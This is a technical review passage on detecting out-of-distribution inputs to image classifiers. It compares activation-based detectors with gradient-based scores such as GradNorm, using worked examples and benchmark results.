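# Parameter gradients as signals of distribution shift, compared with activation-based detectors

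## Detecting distribution shift from inside a trained model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. An ordinary classifier assigns every image to one of the classes it learned, so a medical or driving system that acts on its output needs a separate signal for images unlike those in the training set.

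Many detectors are post hoc, meaning that they work on a finished model without retraining it. The most common are activation-based and use only quantities from the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. A smaller family adds a backward pass and uses the parameter gradient, the derivative of some loss or output for one input with respect to the model's weights. This gradient describes how the weights would have to change for the model to fit the input better. It depends on the model's errors and weights as well as its activations, so it may provide information that activations alone do not. But the backward pass starts from those same activations and a fixed set of weights, so a gradient score may be an activation score in another form.

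### Confident answers to unfamiliar images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) showed a network trained on CIFAR-10 a photograph from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Although none of the ten classes fits a house number, the network gave one of them a probability of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image.

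This can happen because of the softmax, the function that produces these probabilities. The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logits f, and the softmax turns them into probabilities pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so there is no probability left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. With ten classes, a logit that leads nine equal rivals by 7 yields a probability of 0.99, whether the logits are 7 and 0 or 1 and −6. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that small additions to a logit can change the probabilities a great deal because the exponential grows fast. In that paper, a classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

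The large logits have causes earlier in the network. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ID and OOD images. The average activation was nearly the same across units on ID images but varied much more on OOD images, where a few units took very large positive values. The last layer passed these values on to the logits.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a model's maximum probability tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, even when both are high. Although a probability of 0.99 is a poor estimate of the chance that the prediction is right, its rank among other inputs' probabilities still gives some information about whether the input is OOD.

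### New classes, changed appearances and the usual test sets

The house number is an example of label shift in the sense of new classes, because its true label is outside the set the model learned. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a frog appears in fog or in a drawing. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, which introduced the gradient score GradNorm, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) distinguish the two shifts by what the model should do. It should make no prediction for the house number but should still recognise the frog. Most studies of OOD detection, including theirs, test only new classes, so their results provide little evidence about detection under covariate shift.

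However, the test sets do not cleanly isolate new classes. SVHN images also differ from CIFAR-10 images in framing and background, so a detector can score well by responding only to those differences. This problem is smaller for near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, than for far-OOD data, which clearly differ from them. For a CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 images (the same format, with 100 other classes) are near-OOD and SVHN's house numbers are far-OOD. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, measured the statistical distance between a CIFAR training set and several OOD sets, and found that detection tended to get harder as the distance shrank.

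Two families of benchmarks recur in this literature. The smaller one uses CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID set, each of which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. The OOD images come from SVHN, from the scene collections LSUN, iSUN and Places365, and from Textures, a set of close-up images of surfaces. The larger one uses ImageNet-1k as the ID set, which has 1,000 classes and higher-resolution images. Huang and Li assembled its four OOD sets in *MOS* (2021), choosing categories that do not overlap with ImageNet's.

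| OOD set for ImageNet-1k | Content | Images |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | plants and animals from 110 classes | 10,000 |
| SUN | scenes from 50 classes | 10,000 |
| Places | scenes from 50 classes | 10,000 |
| Textures | surfaces in 47 categories | 5,640 |

Choosing images by category does not guarantee that each one is OOD. For example, the Places selection includes hayfields, and ImageNet-1k has a class for hay. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) judged a large portion of the SUN and Places images indistinguishable from ID images, and noted that the "bubbly" texture overlaps with ImageNet's "bubble" class. Some of a detector's apparent mistakes on these sets are therefore labeling errors, and small gaps between detectors there deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues built an alternative, OpenImage-O, by checking 17,632 images individually.

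### From a score to an error rate

A detector computes a numerical score for each input and compares it with a threshold. By the usual convention, a higher score means the input is more ID-like, and the detector accepts the input as ID if the score reaches the threshold. Some papers reverse the sign, but the method is equivalent. Researchers normally set the threshold using only ID data, so that 95% of ID inputs pass.

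The first common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose five ID inputs score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and five OOD inputs score 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The four highest ID inputs score higher than all five OOD inputs, which accounts for 20 of the 25 ID–OOD pairs. The ID input at 3 scores higher than three of the OOD inputs, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 92%. A score unrelated to whether an input is ID or OOD would have an AUROC of 50%.

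The second measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, so the threshold falls to 3. The OOD inputs at 5 and 4 then pass too, and the FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. Lower is better, and an uninformative score would get about 95%. If the ID input at 3 had scored 5.5, the AUROC would have risen from 92% to 100% and the FPR95 would have fallen from 40% to zero. The two measures can rank detectors differently because FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical ID inputs.

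AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so replacing a score by its logarithm, or by any other strictly increasing function of it, changes neither. Two formulas that look unrelated can therefore be the same detector. The two measures also do not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and a deployed system may well receive few OOD inputs among many ID ones.

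### One forward and one backward pass

Suppose a classifier has three classes and two units in its last hidden layer. For one image, the earlier layers produce the feature vector h = (2, 1), the activations that enter the last linear layer. That layer has a weight matrix W, with one column per class, and a bias b, and it computes the logits f = Wᵀh + b. If the columns of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) and the bias is zero, then f = (2, 1, 0). The softmax gives p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), so the model predicts class 1. Activation-based detectors use only this forward pass and compute their scores from h, f or p.

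A gradient detector then needs a loss. In training, the loss compares p with the true label. A test image has no label, so the detector must use another target. One option is the predicted class, which gives a cross-entropy loss of −log p₁ = 0.408. The backward pass starts from the derivative of this loss with respect to the logits, called the residual. For cross-entropy, the residual is p minus the target: (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090).

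The chain rule then gives the derivative for each weight in the last layer. The weight that joins a feature to a class receives the value of the feature times the residual of the class:

- from the first feature, with value 2: −0.670, 0.490, 0.180
- from the second feature, with value 1: −0.335, 0.245, 0.090

These six numbers are the last-layer gradient, excluding the bias, whose gradient is the residual. A training step would subtract a small multiple of them from W, raising the logit of class 1 and lowering the other two. The detector computes the gradient without updating the weights.

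Backpropagation multiplies the residual by W to get the derivative of the loss with respect to h, which is (−0.335, 0.245). It then combines this derivative with the activations entering the layer below to get that layer's weight derivatives, and repeats the process back to the input. The weight derivatives from all layers form the whole-network gradient, which for ResNet-50 has about 25 million entries per image.

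A detector has to reduce a gradient of 25 million numbers to one score, so its designer must choose which loss to differentiate, which layers to include, and how to summarise the result. The house number example shows why the choice of loss matters. If the target is the predicted class, a prediction made with 0.99 confidence leaves a residual close to zero whatever the image shows. The house number would then produce a small gradient for much the same reason that it produced a high softmax probability.

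### Detectors that use only the forward pass

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), maxᵢ pᵢ, is the oldest standard detector, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to beat.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues replaces the probability with log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ), the negative of the free energy. Adding 4 to every logit raises this score by 4 and leaves MSP unchanged, so only the energy score reflects the overall level of the logits. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction removes part of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. The house number and the CIFAR-10 image had softmax confidences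 of 0.99 and 1.0, but energy scores of 7.11 and 11.19.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is in principle aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training pushes energy down on the training data. However, adding a constant to all the logits of an input leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so the loss by itself does not fix the energy level. Trained networks still give ID inputs higher logits, but this is an empirical regularity. *TriScore* (2026) raises the more practical objection that some classes receive larger logits than others on all kinds of ID data, so raw energy mixes these class differences with evidence about the input. To correct for this, it first subtracts each class's average ID logit.

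Other detectors measure distance in the space of feature vectors. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computes the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class and one covariance matrix S shared by all classes. For an input with feature vector h, the Mahalanobis score is maxᵢ −(h − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μᵢ). This is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. The full method also slightly perturbs the input and combines scores from several layers.

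The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of a trained network and rejected normality for each class. Their detector, KNN, makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector h to length one and scores a test input by the negative distance from its vector to the k-th nearest training vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. They found that nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary classifier's features performed poorly without this scaling. However, scaling discards the length of h, which other detectors use.

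ReAct and DICE change the forward pass and then compute the energy score as before. ReAct replaces each entry of h by min(h, c), where Sun, Guo and Li set the ceiling c at the 90th percentile of activations on ID data. This limits the unusually large activations behind many confident errors. Using the clipped features for classification as well lowers ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but the original features remain available for any input that the detector accepts.

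*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) computes how much each last-layer weight contributes to its class, as weight times activation averaged over the training data, and sets all but the largest contributors to zero. Units that contribute little to a class on in-distribution images can add substantial noise to its logit on out-of-distribution images, and zeroing their weights removes that noise. DICE changes the weights without computing any gradients.

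ViM, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses feature information that the logits discard. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so h can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit, and MSP and energy cannot detect such a movement. After shifting the origin to absorb the bias, ViM finds the subspace in which the training features mostly lie and takes h⊥, the part of h outside it. Its score is equivalent to log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) − α‖h⊥‖, where higher means more ID-like. This is the energy score minus a penalty for unusual features, and the constant α puts the penalty on the same scale as the largest logit. ViM combines features with outputs without a backward pass, so it is a demanding baseline for any gradient method whose advantage comes from combining the two.

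### Gradients that are not parameter gradients

Several methods described as gradient-based use gradients with respect to something other than the weights. The best known is ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, which uses the gradient with respect to the input pixels. It divides the logits by a large temperature, often 1,000, and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the highest softmax probability. It then runs the altered image through the network and takes the highest softmax probability, at the same temperature, as the score. The shift tends to raise this probability more for ID images than for OOD images. ODIN uses the gradient only to alter the image. Huang and colleagues found that the shift brought no improvement on ImageNet and set it to zero, so the version of ODIN in their ImageNet comparison uses no gradient.

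*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients of class scores with respect to feature maps, the grids of activations inside a convolutional network. These gradients normally help explain which parts of an image led to a prediction, and Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish them from parameter gradients. One version of GAIA measures the fraction of these derivatives that are nonzero, because Chen and colleagues observed a higher fraction for OOD images. Another uses the average derivative in each channel.

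*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) also uses hidden features. It takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to a late layer's features, sets the 5% most sensitive features to zero, and estimates the new logits from the gradient without a second forward pass. The score is the energy of the new logits. At h, this gradient would be the predicted class's column of W, which is the same for every image with that prediction, so any image-specific information in the gradient has to come from an earlier layer.

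*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) is even further removed from the network's weights, because it takes the gradient with respect to an artificial prototype. It represents each class by a prototype, the class's mean feature vector, and adds one artificial prototype q for OOD data. A softmax over the negative distances from an input's feature vector h to all the prototypes gives a probability for the OOD prototype. The gradient of the loss with respect to q is that probability times the unit vector pointing from q to h. The final score is the distance from this gradient to the nearest gradient among the training data. Once the prototypes are fixed, the gradient depends only on h, so GROOD is in effect an activation-based detector, even though its formula is derived as a gradient.

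Unlike gradients with respect to pixels, hidden features or an added prototype, a parameter gradient describes a change to the model itself, which would also affect its output on other inputs. The inner product of the parameter gradients for a test image and a training image is positive if a small training step on the test image would also reduce the loss on the training image, and negative if it would increase that loss. Parameter gradients can therefore show whether learning a new image would agree with what the model has already learned, which the other gradients cannot.

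## The last layer's gradient and the GradNorm score

A detector has no true label for a test image. It could compute a separate gradient for every class the network knows, but Lee and AlRegib (2020) point out in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. Gradient detectors therefore replace the training loss with a function that needs no label and differentiate that instead. The choice of function determines whether familiar images produce larger or smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones, and a few lines of algebra show why for the last layer.

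### Losses that need no label

Cross-entropy can be computed for any target distribution t whose entries sum to one, not just a true label. The loss is −Σᵢ tᵢ log pᵢ. Since log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), the loss equals log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) − Σᵢ tᵢfᵢ, and its gradient with respect to f is p − t, the residual from the previous section. If the target were p itself, the residual would be zero for every image, so the detector has to use a different target.

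One candidate is the predicted class, written as a one-hot vector with a 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, used this target to find misclassified and adversarially altered images. They expected a larger gradient on mistakes, because a less certain prediction lies further from its one-hot vector and backpropagation starts from that difference. GraN also blurs the image slightly, taking the label from the original and the probabilities from the blurred copy. The residual is then large whenever blurring changes the prediction, so even a confident mistake, like the one on the house number, can leave a large residual. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a small classifier trained on GraN's gradient norms separated misclassified images from correct ones with an AUROC of 89.3%. OOD detection is a different task, and low confidence is a less reliable sign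 that an image is out of distribution than that it is misclassified.

Another candidate for the target is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes probability 1/C. The residual p − 1/C is zero when the network also gives every class the same probability, and largest when it puts all the probability on one class. A confident prediction therefore produces a large residual, whereas it produces a small one when the target is the predicted class.

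Other substitutes have no target. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) differentiates the energy −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), the negative of the energy score. The residual is −p, so the gradient is minus the probability-weighted average of the logits' gradients.

A detector can also skip the loss and differentiate the logits directly. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) distinguishes this option from methods that compare the logits with a label. Backpropagation needs a single number to start from, and the sum of the logits is one choice. Its residual is a vector of ones for every image. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector that uses the largest logit by default, and the residual is then the one-hot vector of the predicted class. Neither residual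 depends on how confident the prediction is, so when two images have the same predicted class, their gradients can differ only through the activations or the way the signal passes back through earlier layers.

Lee and AlRegib instead used what they call a confounding label, which marks several classes as present, or none. Ordinary training never uses such a label. In their experiments it marks all classes as present. Softmax probabilities cannot fit this label because they sum to one, so the loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. The sigmoid function, σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), converts each logit into its own probability. The loss is then −(1/C) Σᵢ log σ(fᵢ), and the residual is (σ(f) − 1)/C.

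The table applies these substitutes to the three-class example from the previous section, where f = (2, 1, 0) and p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The last column gives the sum of the absolute values of the residual's entries.

| Substitute | Residual | Value in the example | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, uniform target | p − 1/C | (0.332, −0.089, −0.243) | 0.66 |
| Cross-entropy, predicted class | p − one-hot vector | (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) | 0.67 |
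| Energy | −p | (−0.665, −0.245, −0.090) | 1 |
| Sum of logits | vector of ones | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Largest logit | one-hot vector | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Binary cross-entropy, all classes positive | (σ(f) − 1)/C | (−0.040, −0.090, −0.167) | 0.30 |

Only the last of these residuals depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 4 to every logit doesn't change p, so the first five residuals stay the same, but the sum for binary cross-entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.01. As with the energy score, using this level as evidence relies on an empirical regularity.

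Whether OOD inputs have larger or smaller gradients than ID inputs therefore depends on the loss. Wu and colleagues write that gradients are generally smaller for ID data because the network has already learned to fit them. This is reasonable to expect when the loss resembles the training loss, but with a uniform target the last-layer gradient tends to be larger for ID data.

A detector trained on examples of both kinds of input can avoid this problem. Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, compared label designs on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a small classifier on the squared gradient norm of each set of parameters, using ID images and images from the OOD set under test. With SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC was 99.90% when the label marked all classes, 99.84% when it marked only the predicted class, and 99.85% for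 the largest logit. On a resized ImageNet set, the same three choices gave 96.88%, 95.09% and 95.85%. The classifier could learn from the examples whether large norms indicated OOD inputs, and in which layers. For a score without such training, the direction must be right in advance, so the choice of loss matters much more.

### Why the last-layer gradient splits into two factors

In the previous section, the derivative for each last-layer weight was the value of a feature times the residual of a class. With r for the residual, that rule is

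∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = hᵢ rⱼ.

The gradient matrix is thus h rᵀ, the outer product of the feature vector and the residual. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the matrix has 2,048 × 1,000 entries, or about two million, but 3,048 numbers determine all of them. The forward pass produces the features directly, and the residual is a simple function of the logits.

The L1 norm of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For an outer product, the double sum separates:

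Σᵢ Σⱼ |hᵢ rⱼ| = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × (Σⱼ |rⱼ|) = ‖h‖₁ ‖r‖₁.

In the three-class example, h = (2, 1) has an L1 norm of 3, and the residual for the predicted class has an L1 norm of 0.67. The product of the two norms is 2.01, which equals the sum of the absolute values of the six weight derivatives in the previous section.

For three of the losses in the table, the L1 norm of the residual is the same for every image. It is C for the sum of the logits, 1 for the largest logit, and 1 for the energy, whose residual is −p, because probabilities sum to one. The L1 norm of the last-layer gradient is then ‖h‖₁ times a constant, which does not change the order of the scores. All three losses therefore give the same detector, which measures only the size of the feature vector. With the L1 norm, the output affects the score only if the norm of the residual varies between images, as it does for the two cross-entropy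 targets and for binary cross-entropy.

None of these scores needs a backward pass, because a program can compute them from h and p in one line of code. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, found that scores designed from activations alone do as well as GradNorm.

### The GradNorm algorithm

GradNorm combines the uniform target with the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient. Huang and colleagues write the loss as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution u to the prediction p, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

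D(u‖p) = −(1/C) Σᵢ log pᵢ − log C.

The term log C is the same for every image and has no gradient, so differentiating D is equivalent to differentiating the cross-entropy with a uniform target. It is also equivalent to averaging the ordinary cross-entropy gradients over all C possible labels. For each test image, the algorithm has six steps:

1. Run the image through the network to obtain the features h and the logits f.
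2. Divide the logits by a temperature T, which is 1 by default, and apply the softmax to get p.
3. Compute D(u‖p).
4. Backpropagate D as far as the weight matrix W of the last layer.
5. Add up the absolute values of all entries of the resulting gradient to obtain the score S.
6. Accept the image as ID if S reaches the threshold.

The method needs no OOD examples and no additional training.

With the temperature included, the divergence is

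D = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T) − (1/(CT)) Σⱼ fⱼ − log C,

and its derivative with respect to the logit fⱼ is

∂D/∂fⱼ = pⱼ/T − 1/(CT) = −(1 − Cpⱼ)/(CT).

Multiplying by hᵢ gives the derivative for the weight Wᵢⱼ. Summing the absolute values over all weights then gives the factorisation that Huang and colleagues derive:

S = UV/(CT), where U = Σᵢ |hᵢ| and V = Σⱼ |1 − Cpⱼ|.

U measures the size of the features, and V measures how far the output is from uniform. Since C and T are fixed, UV ranks images in the same order as S.

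Igoe and colleagues identify V, up to a constant, as the total variation distance between p and the uniform distribution, which is half the sum of |pⱼ − 1/C| and equals V/(2C). With many classes, this distance behaves quite differently from the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If a network with 1,000 classes divides its probability evenly among k of them and gives the rest zero, the distance is 1 − k/1,000. It is 0.999 when one class has all the probability and 0.995 when five classes share it equally, while MSP falls from 1 to 0.2. V hardly changes when the probability is split among a few classes and drops substantially only when it spreads over hundreds. This suits ImageNet, where an ordinary photograph of a dog may fit several breeds.

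### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a classifier with three classes receives three test images. The first is ID, with large features and a confident prediction. The second is OOD, with smaller features and an uncertain prediction. The third is also OOD and has small features, but the network is as confident about it as about the ID image.

| Image | ‖h‖₁ | p | Norm, uniform target | Norm, predicted class |
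|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 4 | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 4.53 | 0.8 |
| Unsure OOD | 2 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| Overconfident OOD | 2 | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 2.27 | 0.4 |

For the ID image, the residual with a uniform target is (0.567, −0.283, −0.283). Its absolute values add up to 1.133, and multiplying by the feature norm of 4 gives a score of 4.53. The factorisation gives the same result: V = |1 − 2.7| + 2 × |1 − 0.15| = 3.4, and UV/C = 4 × 3.4/3 = 4.53. The overconfident OOD image has the same residual but half the feature norm, so it scores 2.27. The unsure image's feature norm and residual are both smaller than the ID image's, and it scores 0.27. Any threshold between 2.27 and 4.53 separates the ID image from both OOD images.

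With the predicted class as target, the residual's absolute values add up to 2(1 − p₁), which is 0.2 for the two confident images and 1.2 for the unsure one. The gradient norms are 0.8 for the ID image, 2.4 for the unsure OOD image and 0.4 for the overconfident one. Since one OOD norm is above the ID norm and the other is below it, no single threshold can separate both OOD images from the ID image. Low confidence increases the norm but small features reduce it, so these two signs of an OOD input partly cancel, whereas both reduce the norm with the uniform target.

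GradNorm can still fail. If the overconfident OOD image had a feature norm of 5, it would score 5.67, higher than the ID image. GradNorm ranks images with the same output probabilities entirely by feature norm, so it needs ID images to have larger feature norms than OOD ones, which the formula doesn't ensure. An ambiguous ID image can also score too low. With a feature norm of 4 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it would score 1.87, below the overconfident OOD image in the table.

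### Results in 2021

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, with the four OOD sets described in the previous section. They compared it with MSP, ODIN, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score, and also tested U and V as separate detectors. All figures are percentages, and the columns for the individual OOD sets show FPR95.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
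|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 | 82.56 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 | 62.02 |
| U alone | 77.84 | 61.90 | 76.42 | 67.84 | 71.00 | 74.65 |
| V alone | 66.14 | 69.49 | 75.95 | 81.13 | 73.18 | 81.66 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 86.31 |

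GradNorm's average FPR95 was 16 percentage points below that of energy, the best of the four existing detectors, which was a large improvement by the standards of 2021. The improvement in AUROC was smaller, at 3.6 points. The Mahalanobis score did better than GradNorm on Textures but was close to useless on iNaturalist. Huang and colleagues suggest that modelling each class as one Gaussian cloud becomes less workable with 1,000 classes.

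The rows for U and V show that the improvement came from combining them. Each factor alone performed about as well as energy in FPR95, but their product beat both factors on all four OOD sets. Evidently, the features often reveal OOD images that the output misses, and vice versa. This supports combining features with outputs, as ViM did the following year without any gradient. It is weaker evidence for using gradients, because both U and V come from the forward pass.

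GradNorm also outperformed energy on a second ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, with an average FPR95 of 41.00% compared with 51.29%. The AUROCs were much closer, at 88.07% and 87.30%, so the improvement on this network was mostly at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, with little change in the overall ranking.

On the smaller benchmarks, Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-20. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 28.39%, compared with 37.16% for Mahalanobis, the next best. With CIFAR-100, it was 56.10%, compared with 70.57% for energy. Results differed widely between OOD sets. For the CIFAR-100 model, GradNorm's FPR95 was much lower than energy's on cropped LSUN scenes (1.12% compared with 21.90%) but higher on Places365 (88.74% compared with 82.55%). Results also varied between networks. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Huang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 96.66%,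 while Lee, Lehman and colleagues later measured 59.43% for GradNorm on a ResNet-18.

Huang and colleagues also compared GradNorm with Lee and AlRegib's method. They objected that this method trains its classifier on images from the OOD sets it has to detect, which a deployed system would not have. When they trained the classifier on the gradients of random noise instead, its average FPR95 on ImageNet was 70.15%. It still beat GradNorm on Textures, at 43.39% compared with 61.42%, but did considerably worse on the other three sets.

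### Varying the target, the norm and the temperature

The experiments with different targets agree with the worked example. When Huang and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with the predicted class, ID images had smaller gradients than OOD images, as expected, but the two groups overlapped heavily. On SUN, GradNorm's FPR95 was 46.48% with the uniform target, 48.35 points lower than with the predicted class. The predicted-class version's FPR95 was therefore about 94.8%, almost exactly what an uninformative score would get. The results for U and V show that the features and the output were each informative on SUN, but in the predicted-class score their effects oppose each other, so multiplying them removed nearly all the benefit at this threshold.

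The choice of norm matters almost as much. An Lq norm raises the absolute values to the power q, adds them up and takes the q-th root, so a higher q gives more weight to the largest entries. The L∞ norm keeps only the largest entry. Average FPR95 on ImageNet was 54.70% with L1, 76.83% with L2 and 83.56% with L∞. Huang and colleagues suggest that L1 works best because it weights all entries equally.

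Every Lq norm of an outer product is the product of the two vectors' Lq norms, so the factorisation allows a more specific explanation. With 1,000 classes, the largest entry of the residual is the maximum probability minus 0.001 for any reasonably confident prediction. The L∞ version of GradNorm is therefore essentially MSP multiplied by the largest activation. MSP alone had an average FPR95 of 76.96% on this network, so multiplying by the largest activation made detection worse. This fits the observation behind ReAct that a few units take unusually large values on OOD images. A norm that emphasises those units gives OOD images higher scores, whereas the L1 norm also counts the many moderate activations.

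Norms with q below 1 give relatively more weight to small entries, and their averages were close to that of L1, at 55.80% for q = 0.8 and 56.54% for q = 0.3. A difference of about one point means little, because Huang and colleagues list nominally the same network at 54.70% in the main comparison and at 55.84% in a later test of model size. The choice of q made much more difference on individual OOD sets. Moving from q = 1 to q = 0.8 lowered FPR95 on Textures from 61.42% to 33.40% and raised it on iNaturalist from 50.03% to 66.25%. L1 has the best average on this collection of OOD sets, but a different collection could favour another norm.

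Temperature affects V but not U. The average FPR95 was lowest at T = 1, but T = 2 was almost as good at 55.19% and did better on both scene collections, SUN and Places. More extreme temperatures in either direction raised the average to about 71%.

At very low temperatures, the softmax puts nearly all the probability on one class for every image. V is then almost constant, so only U still distinguishes between images. At T = 0.0625, FPR95 was 70.95% and AUROC was 74.74%, close to the 71.00% and 74.65% for U alone.

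The poorer performance at high temperatures is more likely due to a change in what V measures than to V approaching zero, the reason Huang and colleagues give. V does approach zero as the probabilities approach 1/C, but shrinking it by the same factor for every image would leave the ranking unchanged. For large T, 1 − Cpⱼ is approximately −(fⱼ − m)/T, where m is the mean logit, so V becomes proportional to the sum of |fⱼ − m|. It then reflects the average spread of all 1,000 logits and is no longer dominated by the few high ones, as it is in the softmax. As the approximation predicts, performance changes little once T is large, with an FPR95 of 70.33% at T = 32 and 70.87% at T = 1,024.

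### Wider networks

GradNorm performed worse on wider networks. Huang and colleagues compared five ImageNet classifiers from the same family, which differ in their number of layers and in a width factor that multiplies the number of channels in each layer.

| Layers | Width factor | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 56.91 | 84.17 |
| 101 | 1 | 55.84 | 84.63 |
| 50 | 3 | 61.74 | 81.89 |
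| 152 | 2 | 61.76 | 81.33 |
| 101 | 3 | 66.20 | 78.89 |

Doubling the number of layers from 50 to 101 at width 1 made almost no difference. Tripling the width raised FPR95 by about 5 points in the 50-layer network and by about 10 in the 101-layer network. Huang and colleagues conclude that too many parameters can make ID and OOD gradients harder to distinguish, and they recommend GradNorm for models of moderate size.

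Because GradNorm factorises into U and V, any loss of performance must come from U, from V or from the way the two combine. The comparison does not report the two factors separately for the wider models. It also has no results for energy or MSP on them, so the decline may not be specific to GradNorm. GradNorm's result of 66.20% on the widest 101-layer network was only about 5 points better than energy's on the narrow one.

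## Whether the last-layer gradient adds anything to activations

Any score based on the last-layer gradient, including GradNorm, can be computed from the forward pass alone, regardless of the loss or how the detector summarises the gradient.

### What the argument rules out

The last-layer gradient is the matrix h rᵀ. For all the losses described above, the residual r depends only on the logits, which h determines because the weights and bias are the same for every image. Two images with the same h therefore have the same last-layer gradient. If one is ID and the other OOD, no detector that uses only this gradient can tell them apart. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the result in information theory that applying a fixed function to a quantity cannot add information about anything else.

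The argument limits how much information the gradient can contain, but not how well a score can perform. A score reduces h to one number, and simple scores such as MSP discard most of what h contains, so the gradient could still lead to a better formula than those already in use.

Huang and colleagues claim that GradNorm captures "joint information" from the features and the output, and they credit the gradient for this. Igoe and colleagues agree that the score is a product of a feature term and an output term, and that on ImageNet the product detects OOD images better than either term alone. They attribute this to combining the terms, which doesn't require a gradient. The two groups still disagree about whether differentiating a loss finds an especially good combination.

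Huang and colleagues found that the norm of the gradient of D(u‖p) was a much better score than D(u‖p) itself. This seems to favour the gradient, but the comparison changes two things at once. D depends only on the output, and taking the gradient norm both replaces D with V and multiplies by the feature norm. Igoe and colleagues ran a fairer test, which compared GradNorm with other products of a feature norm and an output score.

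### ExGrad and the small benchmarks

Igoe and colleagues took trained classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 from a public library and tested each on the other two datasets, which gives six ID–OOD pairs. They used 10,000 test images from each dataset. They compared seven gradient scores, including GradNorm and a new one called ExGrad, with two scores that use only p.

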